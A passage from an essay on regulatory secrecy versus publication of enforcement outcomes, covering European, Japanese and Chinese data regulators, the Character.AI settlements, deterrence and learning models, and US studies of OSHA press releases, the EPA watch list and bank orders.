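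In 2022 France added a simplified procedure for easy, less serious cases. The committee's chair or one of its members decides alone and can impose a fine of at most 20,000 euros. These sanctions can never be made public, according to the explanatory note to an amendment in the Assemblée nationale.

The CNIL issued 83 sanctions in 2025, 16 under the ordinary procedure and 67 under the simplified one, and made ten of them public, according to its *Sanctions and corrective measures* (2026). Since simplified sanctions stay private, all ten must have come from the ordinary procedure. The CNIL kept the other 73 private, including six that its full committee had issued under the ordinary procedure. The proportion was similar in 2024, when it published 12 of 87 sanctions. *Bilan de l'activité contentieuse de la CNIL en 2024* (2025), a review of that year, criticized this for making the regulator's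 approach harder to understand.

By value, however, almost all of the CNIL's fines are public. Its fines for 2025 came to about 487 million euros, of which two named companies, Google and Shein, accounted for 475 million. All 67 simplified sanctions together could have totalled at most 1.34 million in fines. So the French system mostly hides small cases. This is a reasonable way to protect small firms, but the small cases may be the ones most like the problems an ordinary company faces.

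The CNIL partly makes up for this by describing unnamed cases by theme. It reported that in 2025, under the simplified procedure, it had found security failings such as weak passwords and shared accounts at 14 organizations. An IT manager can act on that, but the summary omits how the weaknesses were discovered, whether an intruder had used them, and which repairs worked.

The CNIL sometimes publishes what happened next to the firms it does name, which few of the regulators in the previous section do. On 23 September 2026, it closed the injunction it had issued against Google a year earlier, and it announced the closure on its website (CNIL, 2026).

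### Why one European law produces several publication rules

The GDPR sets common duties and maximum fines but leaves much of the procedure to national law. It requires officials to keep confidential information secret, under EU or national rules, and each authority to publish an annual report. It has no general rule on whether an authority must publish its decisions or name the firms in them. Luxembourg filled this gap with criminal penalties for officials who disclose confidential information, while France let a committee decide in serious cases and ruled out publicity in minor ones. National procedure can also make a dispute public, as happened with Grok, largely because the DPC had to ask a court for an urgent order.

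To make up for some of these differences, the European Data Protection Board has kept a public register of final decisions in cross-border cases since 2020, with summaries in English. This saves companies from searching the websites of some thirty authorities in more than twenty languages. The register also covers some Irish amicable resolutions, which would otherwise leave little public record.

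But the authority that led a case approves the entry under its own national law, so the register cannot override a secrecy rule like Luxembourg's. The register also leaves out purely domestic cases. Only four of the CNIL's 16 ordinary sanctions in 2025 came from the cross-border procedure.

The Amazon decision went through that procedure. Authorities in other countries had a chance to comment on a draft, so regulators across Europe could read reasoning that Amazon's competitors could not. The public could have learned more if the authorities had disagreed and asked the Board to settle the dispute, because the GDPR requires the Board to publish such rulings.

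### Administrative guidance in Japan

Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission (PPC) has three main responses to a firm that mishandles data. It can give informal, non-binding guidance or advice, or it can issue a recommendation. If that recommendation fails, or if the matter is urgent, it can issue a binding order. The law expressly provides for naming a firm only when it disobeys an order.

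*個人情報保護委員会「令和７年度年次報告」のご報告*, by 渡邉 and 越田 (2026), two lawyers at the Tokyo firm Miyake, reviews the PPC's report for the year to March 2026. The PPC gave private businesses guidance or advice 455 times and issued two recommendations and one order, so about 99 percent of these measures were informal.

The PPC names more firms than one might expect from the law. According to the two lawyers, it usually names a firm once a case reaches a recommendation, and sometimes when it has only given guidance. The PPC writes in its report that it may name a firm that offers a widely used service and is likely to harm people's rights, or one that deliberately keeps breaking the law. The order and both recommendations went to two data brokers, both of which the lawyers name. Each had sold personal details knowing that the information might reach fraud gangs.

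The best-known exception to Japan's usual discretion is the PPC's caution to OpenAI. The PPC sent it on 1 June 2023 and released an outline the next day, which Mondaq (2023) called "a rare move". It was the PPC's first guidance to a generative AI platform, according to Atsumi & Sakai's *The first administrative guidance to generative AI platform* (2023). The PPC was mainly worried about sensitive information, such as medical histories and criminal records, in the text that OpenAI collected for training. The outline, in 個人情報保護委員会's *生成 AI サービスの利用に関する注意喚起等について* (2023), told OpenAI to:

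1. try to keep sensitive information out of the material it collects;
2. reduce whatever gets through as soon as possible after collection;
3. delete or anonymize anything that it still finds, before turning the material into a training dataset;
4. stop collecting sensitive information from a particular site or third party if the person concerned or the PPC asks, unless it has a good reason to refuse.

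OpenAI also had to explain in Japanese what it used personal information for. The PPC did not find that OpenAI had broken the law, and the outline sets no deadline and includes no reply from the company. But a team at another AI company could have started work on the four steps immediately. The Garante took until late 2024 to decide its case about the same product, and a court later annulled the decision. The Japanese caution was probably more useful to an engineer than the Garante's decision, even though it had much less legal force.

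Japan may rely less on guidance in future, because amendments promulgated in July 2026 add administrative surcharges, increase penalties and redesign the PPC's orders (三宅法律事務所's *令和８年改正個人情報保護法の公布のご報告* (2026)). If the PPC uses these powers, more cases should end in formal decisions.

### Summonses and "typical cases" in China

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) often begins by summoning a company's representatives to tell them what is wrong and what it expects, usually without publishing any reasons. In 2025 the CAC's local branches summoned representatives of 5,811 websites and platforms, issued 1,646 warnings and fined 521 operators, according to MLex's *China's cyberspace regulator details expansive 2025 internet-enforcement drive* (2026). That is about eleven summonses for every fine. The CAC can choose to publicize a summons, as it did in July 2025 when it called in the chipmaker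 Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chips.

Chinese regulators also publish a few selected "typical cases" or "model cases". On 16 January 2026, the Shanghai office of the Cyberspace Administration of China published eight on data security. It described at least some of the firms only by their line of business, such as a logistics technology company (Digital Policy Alert, *Shanghai Cyberspace Administration published typical data protection enforcement cases including cybersecurity enforcement*, 2026). In *Chinese Regulators Publish New Model Cases on Network Data Security Protection* (2026), the law firm Arnold & Porter treated the cases as practical guidance on how officials read the law.

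Three weeks later, China's market regulator published five typical cases about AI to "effectively guide business entities", according to China IP Law Update's *China's State Administration for Market Regulation Releases Five Typical Cases* (2026). It named at least one of the companies, Shanghai Entropy Cloud Network Technology, which it had fined 62,692.70 yuan for deceptive marketing of AI services, according to Digital Policy Alert's *State Administration for Market Regulation issued CNY 62'692.7 fine* (2026).

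Regulators sometimes name large AI developers. In July 2026 the CAC announced the first results of an investigation into AI services involving Huawei, Alibaba, Zhipu, DeepSeek and Xiyu, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration confirmed enforcement results of AI application investigation* (2026). Whether a Chinese firm is named seems to depend more on what the regulator wants to emphasize than on the stage of the case.

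Typical cases are hard to use as evidence because officials choose them for their message. In the city of Changsha, officials held 259 enforcement interviews in 2025, penalized 15 companies and highlighted seven cases, according to MLex's *China's Changsha cyberspace regulator details 2025 enforcement, flags seven cases*. The seven show what officials care about, but a reader cannot work out from them how common a failure is, or whether other firms did the same thing and were only interviewed.

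### Do these cases support confidentiality?

Supporters of confidential settlement usually argue that it is faster, and the French figures fit this. The CNIL received 16,000 complaints in 2023, far more than a committee could hear one by one, and its sanctions rose from 21 in 2022 to 87 in 2024, according to CNIL's *Sanctions and corrective measures*. The simplified procedure produced 69 of those 87. That procedure bans publicity, but it also has a single decision-maker and a low maximum fine, so secrecy may have contributed little to the increase. It could still help somewhat, because a firm that faces a small fine and no headlines has little reason to hire lawyers. There is no sign that secrecy saved time in the much bigger Amazon case, where the investigation began in 2019, according to Paperjam, and the fine is still unresolved. The PPC, by contrast, published its caution to OpenAI a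 day after sending it.

The Irish government defended section 26A mainly as a way to protect cooperation. The minister said that the DPC's work would suffer if everything people gave it became public. This is plausible for documents, since a firm that expects its internal emails to reach the press will hand over as little as it can. The cases give less reason to think that privacy makes firms change their conduct. X held out through private talks and gave way only when the DPC took it to court, although the threat of a court order may have mattered more than the publicity. In France, 14 of the organizations sanctioned in 2025 under the simplified procedure had failed to answer the CNIL's requests, even though the procedure guaranteed them anonymity.

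Trade secrets are a good reason to redact parts of a document, but not to withhold the whole outcome. The CNPD finally described its findings against Amazon in a few sentences about the legal basis and the information given to users, without revealing anything about how Amazon selects advertisements. The PPC told OpenAI how to handle sensitive data without describing OpenAI's training process. This might be harder if the technical cause were itself a valuable training method, but that was not true of any case here.

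The security argument for withholding a firm's name is strongest while its vulnerability is open, because naming it then may help attackers. The risk is much smaller once the firm has made its repairs. The EU's AI Act also protects some information on grounds of public security. But many of the failures behind Japanese guidance were already familiar to attackers. Firms had left flaws in their remote-access equipment unrepaired after the flaws and fixes were public, chosen easily guessed passwords, or misconfigured their databases. Publishing those causes without names gives attackers almost no help.

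The last of the five reasons, protecting firms from unproven allegations, is the most persuasive. A court annulled Amazon's fine on the second appeal, and no court ever ruled on the DPC's claims against X. Luxembourg's rule is supposed to prevent harm from unproven allegations by delaying publication until the appeals are over, but it had a perverse effect in Amazon's case. The company's name and the size of the fine came out at once, while the findings that the court upheld stayed secret. If the CNPD had been free to publish its reasoning in 2021, marked as under appeal, Amazon would have suffered little extra embarrassment and other advertisers would have had several more years to correct their practices.

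The argument for confidentiality is stronger for a small, unknown firm, because secrecy can protect it completely. Publishing the cause without naming the firm would usually preserve that protection, and the CNIL and the CNPD both publish some information this way.

| Regulator and device | What it releases | To whom | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNPD (Luxembourg), decision | Reasons without the name | Public | After the decision, if the firm is hard to identify |
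| CNPD, publication order | Full or partial decision | Public | Only after all appeals |
| DPC (Ireland), amicable resolution | Result of the complaint | Complainant and firm; selected case studies to the public | At settlement; case studies later |
| DPC, section 26A notice | Drafts and evidence | People involved in the case, who must keep them secret | During the case |
| DPC, Grok court case | Claims and undertaking, with the name | Public | Within days |
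| CNIL (France), ordinary procedure | Named decision, if the committee chooses publicity | Public | Soon after the decision |
| CNIL, simplified procedure | Decision; totals and themes | Firm; public | At the decision; yearly |
| PPC (Japan), guidance | Advice; totals and common causes | Firm; public | At once; yearly |
| PPC, caution to OpenAI | Named outline of the measures | Public | The next day |
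| CAC (China), summons | Demands; totals | Firm; public | At the meeting; yearly |
| Chinese regulators, typical cases | Selected facts, sometimes with names | Public | When the regulator chooses |

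## How secrecy changes a firm's incentives and its rivals' knowledge

A firm that expects its failures to stay private has less to lose from them, and its competitors aren't prompted to look for the same flaw in their own products. Economists have a well-developed theory of how secrecy weakens a firm's incentives, but it usually leaves out what competitors could have learned. That lost knowledge may matter just as much in a young industry where several firms build similar systems.

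### The deterrence condition

In the standard account, a firm takes a precaution if it costs less than the penalty the firm expects to avoid. That is, it acts when

c < (q₀ − q₁) × p × (F + R)

Here c is the cost of the precaution, q₀ is the chance of a failure without it, and q₁ is the chance with it. p is the chance that someone catches a failure, F is the fine or compensation the firm then pays, and R is what the firm loses when customers and investors find out.

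Suppose a chatbot company could spend 4 on age checks that would cut its chance of a serious failure from 10 to 2 percent. If it fails, it has a 50 percent chance of being caught and fined 60. If the case would stay secret, the checks save the company an expected 0.08 × 0.5 × 60 = 2.4 in fines, which is less than they cost, so it skips them. If the regulator would name the company and the bad publicity would cost it another 60, the expected saving doubles to 4.8 and the checks become worthwhile.

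Publication most directly affects R. Naming a firm raises R, while an anonymized bulletin leaves it near zero unless readers can guess which firm it describes.

Publicity could raise or lower p. It can raise p because injured people who hear of one case may realize they have a claim too, and they can share evidence. Secrecy can also keep evidence from the authorities. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, said that confidential settlements and court orders had sealed evidence about a Goodyear tire, "precluding claimants from submitting it to NHTSA". Esquire Solutions' *Why secrecy matters in product liability* quotes this statement and cites a count of at least 41 lawsuits over the tire. But a firm that fears publicity has more reason to hide its failures, which lowers p.

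Publication may change F in private lawsuits, where later claimants can use an earlier payment as a starting point, but it does not change the maximum fine a law allows. It also affects rivals, which choose their precautions based on their own estimates of p and F. A rival that never hears of a penalty will probably estimate them too low.

Publishing the technical cause of a failure can also show rivals which precaution works, so they don't have to pay for the research themselves.

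### The "Secrecy and Safety" model

Daughety and Reinganum (2005), in *Secrecy and Safety*, worked out what happens to a product's safety when its maker settles injury claims confidentially. Their model has one firm, its customers and two periods of sales:

1. The firm buys a technology for making its product. Nobody knows yet how safe the product will be, so customers pay a price that reflects average safety.
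2. The product injures some customers, who all complain. The firm pays a settlement to those who can prove that the product caused the injury, and nothing to the rest. From the complaints, the firm can work out how safe its product is.
3. The firm either keeps the technology or pays for a new one of unknown safety. New customers can see which it has done.
4. The firm sets a new price and sells again.

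Before all this, the firm may commit to open settlements, which requires paying for independent monitoring. Customers in the second period then know how safe a retained technology is; otherwise they see only that the firm kept it and what it now charges. Secrecy also prevents injured customers from sharing evidence, so fewer of them can prove their cases.

The firm's decision in step 3 closely resembles the deterrence condition. It replaces the technology when

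t < N × (μ − θ) × L

where t is the cost of replacement, N is the number of customers, μ is the average safety of a new technology, θ is the safety of the old one, and L is the combined loss to the customer and the firm from each injury. The firm takes the customer's share of the loss into account because customers pay less for a product that might hurt them.

In an invented example, a firm has 1,000 customers and a product that is safe 86 percent of the time. A new technology would cost 5,000 and be safe 90 percent of the time on average. Each injury does 100 in harm, and settling a provable case costs the two sides 40 between them. If a quarter of injured customers can prove their cases under secrecy, L, the harm plus expected settlement cost per injury, is 100 + 0.25 × 40 = 110. Replacing the old technology would save 1,000 × 0.04 × 110 = 4,400, which is less than it costs, so the firm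 keeps it. If three quarters can prove their cases under openness, L rises to 130 and the saving to 5,200, so the firm switches to the new technology.

The harm from an injury is 100 in both cases. The whole difference comes from the cost of settling more claims, so this part of the result depends less on customers' ignorance than one might expect.

Customers' ignorance matters more for sales. A firm with a safer product wants to charge more, but a firm with a dangerous product could charge the same high price to make its product seem safe. In the model, customers guard against this by buying less often when the price is high. The safest products therefore lose the most sales, and the average safety of the products people buy falls. This happens even if secrecy doesn't change how many customers can prove their cases. For some parameter values, the average safety of products sold even falls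 between the model's two periods, although the firm has had a chance to replace a bad technology.

Secrecy can therefore hurt the firm too. Daughety and Reinganum show that a firm would pay to make a credible promise of openness if secrecy only slightly reduced the number of provable claims. They cite General Electric, which hired accountants to verify a promise about its prices for large turbine generators. But they observe that few firms, if any, commit to openness about injuries. Their later paper, *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure* (2008), studies a firm that can either pay to disclose its product's safety or signal it through the price.

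The model doesn't justify banning secret settlements in every case. When a product can injure only its buyers, the firm replaces its technology exactly when a well-meaning planner with the same information would, whether settlements are secret or public. Less safety can then be better overall, because safety costs money. The case for openness is stronger when the product can also injure bystanders. The firm's prices don't reflect bystanders' uncompensated losses, so it replaces bad technology too rarely under either rule, and secrecy usually makes this worse. A ban would also be hard to enforce. If courts refused to seal settlements but still enforced private promises of silence, firms could use those instead.

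The results depend on several assumptions:

- the firm has no competitors;
- it is strictly liable, meaning that an injured customer has to prove what caused the injury but not that the firm was careless;
- every case settles, so no trial reveals anything;
- customers know that the firm settles in secret, and they draw the right conclusions from its prices.

Some of these assumptions fit AI chatbots badly. Many people use chatbots for free, so a higher price cannot signal safety to them. A child may use one without a parent having weighed the risks. If users are less wary than the model assumes, a company loses fewer customers through secrecy and has less reason to be open.

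The most important gap here is that the model has no competitors, so nobody in it can learn from the firm's failure. Daughety and Reinganum (2004) include two competing firms in another model, but each already knows the quality of its own product. That model is about what buyers can work out, so it does not cover a rival that discovers a flaw in its own product by reading about someone else's.

### The Character.AI settlements

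Character.AI lets people chat with AI versions of real and fictional characters. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company, its two founders and Google in a Florida federal court over her 14-year-old son's death by suicide. Her claims included negligence, wrongful death and a defective product. Other families brought similar cases.

In May 2025 the judge let most of Garcia's claims go forward. In *ai chatbot lawsuits*, Moen (2026) reports that she treated the app as a product for claims about its alleged defects, such as the lack of age checks and reporting tools. She was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, which might have had constitutional protection. She ruled only on whether the case could continue and did not decide whether the allegations were true.

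No court will now decide that in Garcia's case, because Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed in principle in January 2026 to settle with several families. The filings contained no admission of liability, and the parties had not disclosed the details of the settlement (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). A law firm seeking a share of the money complained that it had been "left in the dark about the deal", according to Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*.

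Judges had to approve at least some of the agreements because the cases involved minors. At the end of July, the parties were still waiting for approval in Colorado, according to MLex's *Character Tech, Google settle Colorado suits over AI chatbots, parties tell court* (2026). Moen found that a California probate court had approved a "global settlement" with "numerous claimants" in July, and that Garcia permanently dropped her case on 15 October. The terms are not on the public docket.

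Another chatbot company can read the families' allegations and the judge's ruling. It can also copy the changes that Character.AI announced in October 2025, when the company said it would ban users under 18 from open-ended chats and introduced a new system for checking ages. But it cannot learn from the settlement:

- how much the defendants paid, or how they divided the cost;
- whether they promised any further changes to the product;
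- what Character.AI knew about the risks, and when;
- whether the main cause was the model, the design of the characters, the length of the conversations, the missing age checks, or something outside the app.

For an engineer, the most serious omission is the cause of the harm. Nolan mentions experts who suspect that chatbots encourage emotional dependence because they act like people, hold long conversations and remember personal details. A rival could test each of these features in its own product. But without a finding that any of them caused harm here, it cannot tell whether a narrower fix would have worked as well as banning minors from open-ended chats. Parents know that several families sued, but not whether the settlement required the company to make the app safer.

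The fact that a settlement is secret also reveals little about the company. Daughety and Reinganum (2002) modeled a defendant that faces one plaintiff after another and found that the first plaintiff's demand under confidentiality tends to obscure how culpable the defendant is. In their model, then, paying for silence does not reliably mark a defendant as one of the guiltiest.

The settlement is also of little use to a company trying to estimate F. OpenAI faces similar lawsuits from families, and its lawyers would presumably like to know what these claims cost. They can see that Character.AI filed for bankruptcy protection on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), and is trying to sell its assets. The company's chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", as quoted in CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy,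 citing legal and operational woes* (2026). The bankruptcy may well frighten other companies, but they cannot tell how much of the trouble came from the lawsuits. It also shows a limit of the deterrence condition. A company close to bankruptcy cannot pay more than it has, so a larger F may not make it more careful.

There are good reasons to let families settle in private. A trial could expose a dead child's messages and medical history, and some parents would rather have compensation and an end to the case. In *Illuminating secrecy*, Moss lists the usual defenses of confidentiality, which are that it makes settlement easier, saves the courts' time and discourages frivolous copycat suits. He also thinks most analyses of how secrecy affects the incentive to settle have been shallow. Most of the reasons for secrecy apply to the family's private details and the size of the payment, and are much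 weaker for the technical cause, which a company could often describe without mentioning any family.

### Adding what rivals learn

A regulator choosing between secrecy and publication should therefore count a learning gain as well as deterrence. For each failure, this gain is

share of failures reported × number of rivals that check × (chance of the flaw × loss avoided − cost of a check)

In an invented example, one firm fails because of a flaw that each of its nine rivals also has with probability 0.3. An unfixed flaw costs a firm and its users 100 in total. A check costs 5, and any flaw is then repaired for free. One check is therefore worth 0.3 × 100 − 5 = 25 on average.

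Suppose the regulator names the firms that fail, half of failures get reported, and half the rivals check their own systems after each report. Each reported failure then leads to 4.5 checks on average, which avoid losses of 135 and cost 22.5. The net gain is 0.5 × (135 − 22.5) = 56.25 per failure.

Publishing only the cause of a failure makes firms more willing to report, but readers take an anonymous warning less seriously. Suppose that firms report 80 percent of failures and that 40 percent of nine rivals check their own systems after each report. Those 3.6 checks, on average, avoid losses of 108 and cost 18, so the expected net gain per failure is 0.8 × (108 − 18) = 72, compared with zero under full secrecy, when rivals hear nothing.

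Anonymized publication is ahead by 15.75 per failure, so naming is better only if its extra deterrence is worth more than that. If each failure costs 100, naming would have to prevent roughly one additional failure for every six that still occur, before counting what firms spend on the extra precautions.

The ranking is sensitive to the reporting rate. Because there are so few frontier developers, they might expect readers to identify them anyway and report only 50 percent of failures under the anonymized system instead of 80. If everything else stays the same, the anonymized system's gain falls to 0.5 × 90 = 45, and naming is ahead by 11.25 even without extra deterrence. The two systems tie when firms report 62.5 percent of failures under the anonymized system.

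| Rule | Failures reported | Rivals that check | Net learning gain per failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named publication | 50% | 50% | 56.25 |
| Anonymized publication | 80% | 40% | 72 |
| Anonymized, but readers can guess the firm | 50% | 40% | 45 |
| Full secrecy | Does not matter | 0% | 0 |

Judged by learning alone, the policies rank by the share of failures reported multiplied by the share of rivals that check, which is 0.25 for naming and 0.32 for anonymized publication. The frequency of the flaw changes the size of the gap in value but not the order. If each rival had the flaw with probability 0.6, a check would be worth 55, and naming would need extra deterrence worth 34.65 per failure to match anonymized publication.

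One reason so many rivals ignore a check that costs 5 and is worth 30 is that much of the loss may fall on users. If a firm has a 0.3 chance of having the flaw and cares only about its own money, it will check only if it would bear more than about 17 of the loss of 100. Naming could raise that share by showing firms how much a public failure costs. Deterrence and learning are therefore hard to separate, since fear of a penalty is one reason to read carefully about someone else's mistake.

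Firms' willingness to report also depends on what the regulator does with the information, as the Irish government argued when defending section 26A. Morten, a legal scholar who studies secrets held by regulators, weighs this against the risk that keeping technical safety information secret will leave the public unwarned.

To use this calculation for a real industry, researchers would need to measure the reporting rate under each rule. That is difficult because they would have to estimate how many failures firms never reported, perhaps through random audits or confidential staff surveys. They would also need to know how many rivals checked their systems and repaired something afterwards, rather than writing a new policy, and how many had the flaw to begin with.

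The extra deterrence from naming firms is probably the hardest effect to measure. If reported failures fall after a regulator starts naming firms, the firms may have become safer, or they may just be reporting fewer of their failures. A study would be more convincing if it counted outcomes that firms cannot easily hide, such as injuries that hospitals record or defects that inspectors find on unannounced visits.

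## What happened when regulators began publishing outcomes

Several US regulators have begun to publicize outcomes they used to keep private or rarely advertised, and economists have used these changes to estimate how much publicity adds to the effect of ordinary enforcement. Comparing the years before and after such a change can mislead, because regulators often start publicizing outcomes during a crisis, when they are changing other things too. A natural experiment reduces this problem by relying on a rule change or cutoff that the firms did not choose.

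The main studies cover workplace safety, air pollution, banking and financial reporting. In these settings, publicity seems to have changed how named firms, their peers and regulators behaved, though not always for the better.

### Workplaces near a named employer

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) inspects workplaces and fines employers for hazards such as missing guardrails. In May 2009 its headquarters told regional offices to issue a press release whenever the penalties from an inspection were at least $40,000 in most regions, or $45,000 in the others. Each release named the employer and described the violations, and the offices sent it to local newspapers and trade publications. David Michaels, who led OSHA from 2009 to 2017, called the policy "regulation by shaming".

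Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, treated the cutoff as an experiment. A workplace with $41,000 in penalties is probably much like one with $39,000, but OSHA was more likely to publicize the first. Johnson was mainly interested in their peers, which he defined as workplaces in the same sector within 5 kilometers. He counted the violations that inspectors found at these peers over the next three years, and Johnson's appendix gives the figures for each step of the estimate:

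1. Peers of workplaces just above the cutoff had 0.40 fewer violations per inspection than peers of workplaces just below it.
2. OSHA did not follow its own rule closely. Crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only 24 percentage points.
3. If the press releases caused the whole difference, each one must have prevented about 0.40 ÷ 0.24, or 1.7, violations per peer inspection.
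4. Peers below the cutoff averaged 2.3 violations, so this is a fall of about 73 percent.

The estimate that the releases removed three quarters of violations is imprecise, even though it is based on 9,761 inspections around some 480 penalized workplaces. Its 95 percent confidence interval ranges from a drop of about 19 percent to a drop of 100 percent. There is much stronger evidence that the releases reduced violations than that they reduced them by three quarters.

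Johnson's case that the releases caused the improvement is strong. OSHA told only its own staff about the cutoff, so employers could not aim to stay below it. In an earlier draft, Johnson (2017) found no sign that inspectors had nudged penalties across it. He also looked at the years before 2009, when only OSHA's offices in New England and the Southeast already used a $40,000 cutoff. Peers improved after a neighbor's penalty passed $40,000 in those two regions but not elsewhere. A large fine without a press release therefore seems to have had little effect on neighbors. Workplaces in other sectors did not improve, even when they were close by.

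The draft also counts the inspections that OSHA makes after a worker dies or an accident puts at least three workers in hospital, events that employers would find hard to hide. Among peers of workplaces just above the cutoff, there were 0.13 fewer of these inspections over three years, a drop of 47 percent. Such accidents are rare, so this result is less certain than the one for violations, but it suggests that employers made their workplaces safer and didn't just prepare for inspections.

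The study provides less evidence about publicizing small violations, because only about 1 percent of inspections led to penalties above the cutoff. Edwin Foulke, who ran OSHA from 2006 to 2008, pointed out in Safety+Health's *‘Regulation by Shaming’* (2020) that an employer with a hundred minor violations and a $5,000 penalty would get no press release. He also doubted that anyone could attribute a fall in injuries to press releases when so many other things affect safety. Johnson's comparison around the cutoff answers much of this objection, since those other things should be about the same on both sides.

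### Where the figure of 210 inspections comes from

Johnson's best-known claim is that OSHA would need 210 additional inspections to achieve as much as one press release. The calculation uses a wider circle of peers, within 50 kilometers. At that distance a release reduced violations by 0.66 per inspection from an average of 2.2, or about 30 percent. Johnson told Safety+Health that OSHA carries out about 311 inspections of such peers in the three years after a typical release. He took from earlier research the estimate that inspecting a workplace reduces violations at its next inspection by 48 percent. The number of equivalent inspections is then

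peers inspected × fall from a press release ÷ fall from an inspection

which is 311 × 0.30 ÷ 0.48, or about 194. This is slightly below the published 210, so Johnson must have used slightly different inputs.

The result depends heavily on how many peers one counts. In his 2017 draft, Johnson counted only the roughly 20 inspections within 5 kilometers and concluded that a release was worth "at least 40" inspections, although the effect on each nearby workplace was about the same in both versions. The same formula also gives anything from about 50 to 340 inspections within the margin of error for the 30 percent figure.

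The figure may be too low because it leaves out peers that OSHA never inspected, which may also have become safer. It could also be too high, because it assumes that an ordinary inspection improves only the workplace inspected. If neighboring workplaces hear about the inspection and improve too, a press release replaces fewer inspections.

OSHA could not replace inspections with press releases, because each release requires an inspection that has found something serious. The figure is better understood as an estimate of how much OSHA gains by publicizing a case it has already brought.

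### Why the neighbors improved

An employer might respond to a neighbor's bad press because it fears the same treatment, or because it has learned something useful. Johnson's evidence mostly supports fear, particularly of how workers would react. Within 10 kilometers, a press release led to about 1.8 fewer violations per inspection in counties where unions were relatively common, and to no measurable change where they were rare. Unionized workers can use bad publicity to demand safer conditions. Customers can also react. Starbucks stopped buying from a flavoring manufacturer a week after OSHA publicized the manufacturer's violations, according to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy.

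Johnson also tested whether employers were reading the releases to find out what OSHA was looking for. If so, they should have fixed the kinds of violation that OSHA had found at the named workplace. Those violations fell by 0.22 per inspection, but all other violations fell by the same amount, which suggests a general effort to improve. The publicized kinds were less common to begin with, though, so the drop was about 25 percent for them and 15 percent for the rest. Some employers may therefore have used the releases to learn what to fix.

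Publicity may also prompt employees of other firms to report their own employer after reading about a case. Heese and Leonelli (2025) studied this in *The Effects of Regulators' Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, using tips that workers sent to OSHA between 2003 and 2023. They compared counties where OSHA had issued a press release with counties in the same state where it had inspected the same industry at about the same time but imposed a fine below the cutoff for a release. Their sample contains 554 releases and 29,481 tips.

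After a release, tips about other workplaces in the same county and industry rose by about 15 percent. These industries averaged 0.79 tips a month, so the increase over six months was only about 0.7 tips per release, or roughly 400 tips across all 554 releases. Heese and Leonelli estimate that these tips led to 172 more inspections, which found 845 violations.

Tips increased mainly when the release told workers how to complain and when a news outlet covered it. Workers reported problems related to the violations in the release, while tips on unrelated subjects did not clearly increase, so at least some employees were learning from the published case what counts as a violation. As in Johnson's study, the effect was concentrated where unions were strong, possibly because workers there had less reason to fear retaliation.

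This comparison is somewhat looser than Johnson's because the publicized employers had also received bigger fines, and news of a big fine can spread through a town without a press release. Heese and Leonelli got consistent results from several other methods, including one that relies more directly on the cutoff, so the bigger fines are probably not the whole explanation. Their estimate for injuries is harder to believe. They calculate that the releases prevented 144 injuries over the longer term, which implies a drop of nearly half. Less than one additional tip per release could hardly have caused that drop alone.

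Tips probably explain only a small part of the effect Johnson found. The increase in tips faded after about six months, whereas peers were still committing fewer violations in the third year after a release. A release may prompt a short burst of complaints but worry managers for longer. Together, the two studies show that publicity can make workplaces safer while bringing more violations to light, so a regulator should not assume that a rise in complaints after it starts naming firms is bad news.

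### What happened to the named firms

Johnson has much weaker evidence on the publicized workplaces. Those just above the cutoff had 1.4 fewer violations at later inspections than those just below it, compared with an average of 2.5. But this estimate comes from only 468 inspections. It shrinks by more than half and loses statistical significance once he removes inspections prompted by complaints, referrals or accidents. Employers just below the cutoff had also received a large fine, so publicity may have had little additional effect.

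A pollution list gives a better view of what happens to firms when they are named, because it was secret at first. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) kept a monthly watch list of facilities with serious or chronic violations that had gone at least nine months without formal enforcement. In 2011 the Center for Public Integrity, a nonprofit newsroom, and the broadcaster NPR obtained the list through a freedom of information request. Within days of their reports, the EPA began posting it online. The September 2011 version listed 383 facilities, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Many Americans left behind in the quest for cleaner air*.

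*The Clean Air Act Watch List* (Evans, 2016) separates the effect of being on the list from the effect of its publication. Evans estimates that listing reduced the average probability of a violation by 10 to 15 percentage points, and that the public release reduced it by 15 to 23 points. Private attention from the regulator apparently improved compliance, and publicity had at least as large an effect.

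The EPA published the facilities' names and warned that the violations were unproved, but it kept the reasons for each listing confidential. This was roughly the opposite of an anonymized bulletin, and engineers at other plants would have learned almost nothing about what to fix. If Evans is right, publishing a firm's name can by itself put considerable pressure on the firm, even without a finding of guilt.

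These effects may be smaller than they appear. The EPA released the list during a national news series on air pollution, so the list was not the only reason residents and local reporters were paying attention to these facilities. Facilities also tend to be listed when their records are at their worst, and some would have improved anyway.

Published outcomes also reach investors. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reviews companies' financial filings and sends comment letters asking them to explain or correct items in them. In 2004 it decided to publish the letters and the companies' replies after each review ended. Duro, Heese and Ormazabal (2019) measured how strongly share prices reacted to companies' quarterly earnings after an SEC review. The reaction was stronger once the letters were public, which suggests that investors found the reported earnings more informative.

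This study is the least direct, because share prices reflect what investors believe about a company's accounts, and investors could be wrong. American companies were also adapting to the accounting reforms that followed the Enron scandal, and those reforms alone may have made earnings more credible. The case is still useful because publishing a comment letter is much milder than publishing a fine. The letter contains the regulator's technical questions and the company's answers, usually without accusing anyone of breaking the law.

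US bank regulators have been able to issue formal enforcement orders since 1966, for example to make a bank raise more capital, but they generally kept these orders secret for more than two decades. In 1985 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, proposed to publish them. Banks warned that publication could cause runs, and only 57 of the 768 comments on the proposal supported it. After a wave of failures among savings and loan associations, which mainly lent for housing, Congress required regulators to publish their orders in August 1989.

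Kleymenova and Tomy (2022), in *Observing Enforcement*, compared orders issued before and after the law. They found the secret orders through published terminations. When a regulator ended an old order after 1989, it had to publish the termination, which named the bank and gave the date of the original order. An earlier version of the paper, *Regulators’ Disclosure Decisions* (Kleymenova and Tomy, 2019), covers 1,105 banks that received their first order between 1985 and 1997.

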